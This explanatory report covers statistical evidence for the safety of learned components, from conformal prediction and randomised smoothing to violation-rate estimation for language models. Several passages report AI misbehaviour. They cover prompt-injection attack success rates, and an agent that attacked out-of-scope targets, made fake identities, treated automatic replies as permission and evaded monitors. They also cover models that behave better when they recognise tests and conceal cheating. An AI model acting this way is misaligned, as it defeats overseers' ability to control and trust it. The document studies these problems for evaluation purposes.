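A program can perform much worse in use than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) studied software from the medical-records company Epic that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking of patients by risk.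 Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the program scored 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those in which the patient had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Some of the gap between the reported and measured scores may come from different definitions of sepsis, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of different patients.

### What testing by condition can repair

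If the maker measures the miss rate separately in each condition, it can recalculate the overall rate for any new mix of conditions. It can also set a limit for each condition. If the detector meets every limit, the overall rate can't exceed the highest one, whatever the mix.

Herd and colleagues combine the success rate in each condition with an estimate of how often that condition occurs. For their object detector, this gave the same overall success rate for finding people as simply pooling the results, but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for conditions with few pictures and for doubt about how common each condition is. The uncertainty was still small in absolute terms, since the common conditions had thousands of cases.

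The calculation depends on sorting the results by the correct conditions. In one experiment, Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk. The estimated performance in fog rose because the 22 genuine fog results were too few to offset the mislabelled ones. Prior assumptions also matter where data are scarce. Replacing a pessimistic prior with an optimistic one raised the estimate for fog from 22% to 28%, but made almost no difference for clear days.

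Testing by condition can't help with a condition that nobody listed. It also assumes that the rate within each condition stays the same. If a city replaces its street lamps with a different colour of light, the detector's 5% miss rate in night rain may change, and recalculating the mix will not reveal the change.

### What monitoring and retesting can repair

A car can monitor its surroundings and slow down or stop when they differ from the test conditions. For their parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five grades by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60. They also use simulated drives to learn the limits for safe operation, but engineers would have to check the results. Under their example rules, a car at 60 km/h in dry weather can satisfy both a rule that permits operation and one that forbids it.

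Monitoring a component's outputs is easy, but the results can be ambiguous. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that the share of patients for whom Epic's program raised an alert each day more than doubled when the pandemic arrived, from 9% to 21%. Many of the new patients were gravely ill, so staff could not tell from the count alone whether the additional alerts were wrong.

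To monitor the failure rate itself, somebody has to find out when the component was wrong. In the rainy city, the detector would miss one pedestrian in 93 encounters instead of one in 671. A maker with a large fleet could notice this quickly, but only by counting pedestrians the detector had already missed. Running a new detector in shadow mode, where software records its outputs but doesn't act on them, keeps its misses from causing harm, but someone must still determine what the right outputs would have been.

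Once the maker finds the problem, it can retrain the detector on pictures of night rain. Retraining can introduce new errors, so the maker has to repeat the tests for every condition, including daylight. As Littlewood and Wright warned, a bad component may eventually pass by luck. If 14 versions all exceed the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Reusing the old test pictures is worse, because developers who have seen the results can tune the next version to those pictures. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the same problem in medicine, where statisticians still lack good methods for updating a model with new patient data without weakening its evaluation.

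A retest also gives no evidence of how the component will perform after the next change in the world. Its results carry over to use only if the component behaves as it did in the test, and a language model that can recognise tests may not.

### Conformal prediction

Developers can also attach a margin of error to each output. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, does this with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the component works internally.

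Suppose the detector also estimates the distance to each pedestrian. The developers compare its estimates with the measured distances in 999 pictures held back from training, and the 990th smallest error is 1.8 metres. The system then reports every estimate as a range of 1.8 metres either side, so 30 metres becomes "28.2 to 31.8 metres". The range will contain the true distance for at least 99% of new pictures, and the braking controller can plan for the nearer end.

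In general, for n held-out examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest error, where

> k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, k is 990. If a new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all the errors. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, and so of not exceeding the threshold. A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its ranges may be too wide to be useful.

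The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that the 1,000 pictures were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent samples from one operational profile meet this requirement, but successive video frames do not, nor do calibration pictures taken in summer if the component is then used in winter.

Even with exchangeable data, the 99% is an average over conditions. If night rain accounts for 1% of encounters, the ranges could miss the true distance in all of those encounters and contain it in all the rest, and coverage would still be 99%. If night rain then rose to 20% of encounters, coverage would fall to 80%. The 99% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. With 999 pictures, the true coverage of a particular threshold will usually lie between 98.3% and 99.5%.

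Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each condition, which protects against changes in the mix of conditions but requires enough pictures of each. Another method, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), adjusts the threshold during use, widening the ranges after a miss and narrowing them after a success. This keeps the long-run share of misses near its target even when the data change, but the system has to learn the true answer after each prediction. The guarantee also provides little assurance about any particular moment, such as the first night of rain.

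### When an attacker chooses the input

So far, the inputs have arrived by chance. An attacker can try many inputs and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

> probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A 95% chance takes 299 attempts, by the same formula that gave the 299 tests. Lowering the success rate to 1 in 10,000 raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance to about 6,900, which may not stop an attacker who can automate them.

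Real attempts are not independent. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong prompt injections, the hidden instructions that CaMeL guards against. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Attempts probably failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded easily on others. Newer models have replaced this one, but the results show why a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

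Attackers can also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original rates were averages over attacks that were not designed to defeat the specific defence being tested.

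Security engineers argue that a low average attack success rate does not make a system secure. The average depends on which attacks the testers tried, and a real attacker can try others. Once an attacker finds an input that works, it may work every time and on every copy of the system.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied this reasoning to prompt injection in guidance from December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older weakness that can make a database run data as commands. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely by marking which part of a request is data, because the database will then never run that part as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never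 be able to eliminate prompt injection, and calls these models "inherently confusable".

The guidance says developers can lower the attacks' success rate, for example by marking outside text or training the model to prioritize its user's instructions. It warns against products that claim to stop the attacks completely. It puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what a successful attack can do. For example, it recommends that a model reading text from an outside party have no more privileges than that party. David C writes that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

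A low success rate can be a good defence when attackers get few attempts and learn little from the failed ones. A random guess at a four-digit bank PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The machine blocks a stolen card after three wrong guesses, so the thief's total chance is 0.03%, and each wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. Operators of AI systems can limit attempts to some extent by logging failed actions, as the NCSC recommends, and blocking the source. But they usually can't stop an attacker from practising on another copy of the same model.

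### Randomised smoothing

Defenders of statistical methods have a stronger reply: random sampling can also support claims about the worst case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove such a claim for image classifiers. Their method treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks too large for most proof tools.

The method replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. To certify the answer, it takes four steps:

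1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common answer as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often the candidate appears.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower limit, p, on how often the candidate would appear over all possible noise. The calculation has a confidence level of 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, it reports the candidate together with a radius R. Otherwise it abstains.

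The radius is

> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. (The full formula is R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper limit on the share of the second most common answer. The short version assumes that q is 1 − p, the worst case.)

Suppose a simplified detector answers only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The detector answers "pedestrian" for 97,900 of the 100,000 noisy copies. Allowing for chance, the true share is at least 97.7%, so R = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The smoothed detector will therefore answer "pedestrian" for every picture within a distance of 1.0 from this one. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. An attacker could reach a distance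 of 1.0 by changing one pixel from black to white, or by changing 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

When an attacker alters the picture, its noisy copies all shift by the same amount, so many of them still resemble copies the system might have drawn from the original. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues work out which network, of all those consistent with the count, would lose the most votes from this shift. In the example, that network would still answer "pedestrian" for 84% of the copies after a change of 0.5. The share would fall to half only when the change reached 1.0.

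Making more attempts no longer helps the attacker, because the claim covers every change within the radius. The statistics remain valid whatever change the attacker chooses, because the defender chooses the noise. As in the randomised test for prime numbers, the randomness comes from the procedure, so nobody needs to know how often different pictures occur in use. The 99.9% is the confidence that the certificate for this picture is correct.

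### The limits of a certificate

Like any proof of robustness, a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. A radius of 1.0 also excludes some changes too small to notice. Changing each of the 360,960 pixels in SMIRK's camera image by one step out of 255 would be invisible, but it moves the image a distance of about 2.4. Rain changes most pixels by far more. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has a similar mismatch in applying smoothing to a system that detects attacks on computer networks. Its certificates limit the total change to an input, while its test attacks limit the largest change to any one feature. The system resisted those attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, but the paper describes this as only a consistency check, because the certificates do not cover every attack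 of that kind.

Certification is slow, taking Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up by calculating much of the effect of the noise instead of sampling it, but even a tenth of 110 seconds is far too long for a moving car. Cohen and colleagues' system could answer without a certificate in only 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but it abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% using 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the system abstain often with a change just inside the radius, so a car would need a safe way to respond when it gets no answer.

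Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues chose for radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 had ordinary accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the answer is both right and certified to a given radius, was lower still. It has improved a great deal since then:

| Work | Type of guarantee | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
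|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 99.9% confidence per picture | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 99.9% confidence per picture | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Certain | – | 22.4% | – |

Most of the progress in smoothing came from using the kind of network that generates pictures to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaning itself causes a distribution shift, because the cleaned pictures differ from the real ones the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier on randomly chosen cleaned pictures raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 54% to 59%, and retraining it on especially misleading ones raised it to 64%. They certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the true value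 of the 64% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by building networks whose output cannot change by more than the picture does, measured as a distance. If such a network's score is 0.8 above the point at which its answer would change, no alteration smaller than 0.8 can change the answer. A single run therefore gives a logical guarantee, with no confidence level. However, this constraint lowers accuracy. Their largest network, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0 and classified only 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising as the networks grew, so the loss may shrink.

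Certified accuracy can also fall when conditions change. If a system certifies each new picture during use, its guarantee of stability holds in any conditions, including rain at night. But in unfamiliar conditions it may certify fewer pictures, and more of its stable answers may be wrong.

Smoothing answers the security objection only where engineers can limit how far an attacker may change the input. Such a limit is reasonable for someone who can put a small sticker on a road sign, but not for prompt injection, because the attacker can write the whole message and no short distance separates harmless messages from harmful ones. For an agent that reads email from strangers, fixed rules about which actions it may take therefore give a stronger guarantee.

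## What can be required of language models and agents

Fixed rules about actions suit an email agent because it has few tools and its operator knows them all. The language model inside the agent has far more uses. It may draft a speech for one person, explain a blood test to another and repair a third person's database. Its developer has to state requirements that fit all its uses without knowing in advance what they will be.

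### No single task, domain or judge

General-purpose models cause problems for all four approaches to learned components. People can keep a model out of critical functions only if they know when it is performing one, but an engineer who copies code from a chatbot into a medical pump's software may not tell anyone. Neither a proof nor a surrounding program like CaMeL can establish that a model's legal advice is sound.

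A tolerance requires an operational profile, but a model that accepts any text has no fixed operating domain, and the mix of requests changes whenever people discover a new use. A tolerance also requires somebody who can judge each output. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets a requirement. If one doctor would reject 2% of a model's answers and another would reject 6%, the model has no single failure rate.

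Tan's solution is to set requirements for each piece of work instead of for the model. In a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, Tan divided the work into 17 units and decided separately how AI could take part in each. A model wrote the program that draws the part, and the result passed all 23 of the fixed checks run by conventional software at the first attempt. Established software did the stress calculations. Where Tan lacked evidence that a calculation was fine-grained enough, good stress figures did not count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer. Tan would allow statistical acceptance of a model's work only if the same kind of task keeps recurring, the model and its settings stay fixed, and there are trusted answers to compare the work against.

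This restores most of what a tolerance needs, but only for an organisation that controls its own workflow. The developer of a public chatbot can't divide its users' requests this way. It also can't replace the missing judge with a vote among several models because, as Tan notes, researchers who compared more than 350 language models found that the models' errors were substantially correlated.

### Deliberate sampling and accidental variation

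A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The surrounding program then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even when they are set to always choose the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, investigates why. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A tiny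 difference is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines attributes the problem mainly to changes in batch size. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order.

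*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), published by Morph, which sells AI coding tools, describes an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. The answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the test used calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Morph estimates that full repeatability requires about 34% more computation.

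Repeatability lets investigators replay a failure, and it lets a developer attribute a changed answer to a new prompt or model version rather than to a busy server. But as Tan writes, "repeatability is not validation". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Willison (2024), observe that people expect AI in consumer products to work deterministically, like other software. A product that was consistently wrong would probably not satisfy them.

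A repeatable test can also mislead if the product uses random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Even if an operator runs a model repeatably, its failures still depend on the inputs it receives, as a frozen pedestrian detector's do.

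### Rules in words, checked by rates

Developers usually state what they want from a model in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. A rule such as "stay within the scope the user has authorised" reads like a logical specification, because a single unauthorised action breaks it. Developers can't check every situation, so they write scenarios in which the model might break the rule and run the model on them. A person or another model then marks each violation, which gives a violation rate for those scenarios.

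The wording of the rule affects the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran cyberattack tests in which agents could attack a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but nobody told the agents what they could and could not do with the live internet access they had for downloading tools. Some agents then acted outside the test network, and AISI identified the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause. A tester who counts such an action as a violation is applying a boundary that the testers intended but did not fully write down.

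A rule about scope also has to penalise excessive caution. An agent that stops to ask permission at every step would never exceed its authority but would be useless. A full specification would therefore set separate limits on unauthorised actions and needless interruptions, just as a specification for a pedestrian detector limits both misses and false alarms.

### Error bars on a violation rate

Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 3 of 1,000 independent trials. The best estimate of its violation rate is 0.3%. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

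> 0.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.003 × 0.997 ÷ 1,000) = −0.04% to 0.64%

A negative rate is impossible, and the formula is unreliable for such small counts. An exact method finds the true rates at which the observed count would be surprisingly high or surprisingly low:

- If the true rate were 0.06%, three or more violations would occur only 2.5% of the time.
- If it were 0.87%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

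The interval is 0.06% to 0.87%. For a service that handles a million similar requests a day, that corresponds to about 600 to 8,700 violations daily. The test supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 0.8%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, whereas testers often create a large test set by rewording a small number of scenarios. If each scenario appears in m wordings, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same scenario, then n trials carry about as much information as

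> n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 scenarios in ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth about 182. If all three violations came from one scenario, the test has found only one scenario in 100 that produces violations. The true share of such scenarios could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Sampling 1,000 answers to one prompt has the same weakness, because it measures the violation rate for that prompt precisely but provides almost no evidence about others.

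For example, after some agents left the test network, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. It warned that these were not separate incidents, since they came from only 10 runs. Such actions therefore occurred in 8% of the runs, and dividing 19 by 122 would overstate this as 16%. The 8% figure also combines different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

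Testers can save computing time by stopping once an estimate is precise enough, and AISI's open-source tool optstop automates this. They should not stop just because the violation rate looks low at that moment, since that is another way of testing until a bad model passes by luck.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a model breaks a rule once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day, it will break the rule about once a day. Ordinary testing would need about three million trials without a violation to show that the rate is no higher. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of failure from far fewer trials.

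#### Wu and Hilton's small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top choice, in a setting simple enough to check the estimates. They used three tiny language models at temperature 0 and drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words. They ran the models on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs.

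One approach, importance sampling, oversamples inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and a search makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as common. The output should appear in about 100 of 10,000 samples. Each appearance is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

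The other kind, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that causes the rare output. The main version records the internal numbers from which the model computes its output and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records become 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

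Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic code. Finding an input that produces a particular output would be practically impossible, although one could estimate that output's probability by treating the code's output as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour might present a similar problem.

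Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities. Those probabilities would be unknown in real use. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

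They also present a new estimator that calculates the probability of a rare event from a series of more common steps leading to it. If an event requires six steps, and each has a one in ten chance once the previous step has occurred, its probability is one in a million, but a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this estimator beat activation extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The tests again used tiny models producing single tokens, which is far from estimating how often an agent will exceed its authority.

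#### Forecasting the worst request

A request can have a small probability of producing a harmful answer even if every answer seen so far was harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability in commercial models for each request in a small test set, then use the largest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

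The method assumes that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. Suppose that the worst request in a typical hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. The method fits a straight line relating −log(−log p) to log n, where p is the probability for the worst request in n, using the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

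Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

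An error of a factor of ten is large for a safety limit, but an estimate with that error may still distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. The more serious restriction is that Jones and colleagues assumed later requests come from the same source as the test requests. They did not test what happens when the mix of requests changes or attackers adapt.

#### Using an unsafe copy of the model

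Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's answers instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal numbers so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered model, and correct for how much more likely the change made each answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

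They then reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to attack the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester could therefore measure the original request perfectly and still learn little about how the model responds to rewordings of it.

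The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another model to decide which answers are harmful. If that judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an estimated harm rate of one in 10,000 could consist entirely of false alarms. Better sampling can't correct this, so the judge's accuracy may be the main limit on estimates for very rare failures.

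### Scope violations and the release decisions of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The 0% result can't be interpreted without the sample size.

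AISI tested Astra before its release and ranked the two models in the opposite order. The tests involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no attack reached a real system.

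The number of runs also affects how precise these rates are. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If those were the numbers, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and GPT-5.5 could have a true attack rate of 6% and still make no attacks in the test.

OpenAI's results and AISI's can both be correct, because a violation rate depends on the scenarios tested as well as on the model. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of the increase may reflect Astra's greater ability. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate in general. These included creating fake identities to deceive developers and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

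Some runs show how hard it can be to decide what counts as a violation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous wording can't explain all the violations.

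If "stay within scope" were an absolute requirement, any one of these runs would have shown that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI released the model anyway, with monitoring and other safeguards. In effect, OpenAI applied a tolerance that took account of the enclosing software.

On September 28, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off. In this case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to abandon a difficult task, but more likely to continue without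 permission or to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

Neither article gives the standard as a number. Without a stated tolerance, sample size and set of scenarios, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed the standard GPT-6 had met or the standard had changed. The decision is still evidence that a developer will hold back a more capable model because of a behavioural test.

AISI has since tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but only for its ability to attack, not for whether it respects limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model took control of a well-defended simulated company network that contained no deliberate weakness. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had again disabled the model's safeguards, and the network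 had no human defenders. Such results matter when setting the tolerance, because the harm from a single out-of-scope action grows with the model's capability. A rate of such actions that was acceptable for a weaker model may therefore be too high for a stronger one.

### When a model recognises a test

These rates are useful only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may recognise signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or a scenario that resembles a published test, and behave differently.

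Suppose that a model recognises 90% of test scenarios and breaks a rule in 0.1% of those, but breaks it in 4% of the scenarios it takes for real:

> measured rate = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%

The rate would be 4% in real use, where the model has no test to recognise. That is about eight times the rate in testing. More trials would not correct the estimate. After 100,000 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 0.45% to 0.53%, which is narrow but excludes the rate in real use.

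*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, in which case it would not carry over fully to real use.

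A model's belief that it is in a simulation could also raise a measured rate, because the model might attack a target that it would leave alone if it thought the target was real. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, so 29.2% could be too high or too low for real conditions. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

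One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. This is good evidence for those models and scenarios, but a later model may be able to tell the two apart. Wu and Hilton suggest a different use for their methods, which is to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model could meet in use. Such an estimate would not depend on any one test looking real, but nobody can yet calculate it for a large model.

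Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to complete tasks by unintended or unauthorised means, and that the models did not reliably disclose this when asked. Their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Developers can also count violations in real use, which avoids the problem of unrealistic tests but finds failures only after they happen. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools for this purpose. The count leaves out any violations the monitors miss, and OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage.

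## What laws and standards now accept

OpenAI applied its own standard when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Makers of factory controls, aircraft and cars also have to satisfy standards committees and regulators, who ask for several kinds of evidence. Unlike laws, standards are usually voluntary, although a customer, an insurer or an assessor may insist on them.

### Failure targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions in general, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the standard has no official status under any EU directive, but industry uses it widely.

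A company's engineers estimate how much risk a function has to remove and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The SIL limits how often the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, may fail dangerously. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the limit is a probability of failure per demand. Otherwise it is a rate per hour.

| SIL | Failures per demand | Tests without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Time without a failure |
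|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The two columns on testing, which are not part of the standard, show how much testing would confirm the looser end of each band with 95% confidence. Testers with a good simulator could confirm any of the limits per demand. Of the hourly limits, only SIL 1 is easy to confirm, since 100 copies of a product could supply 34 years of operation in about four months.

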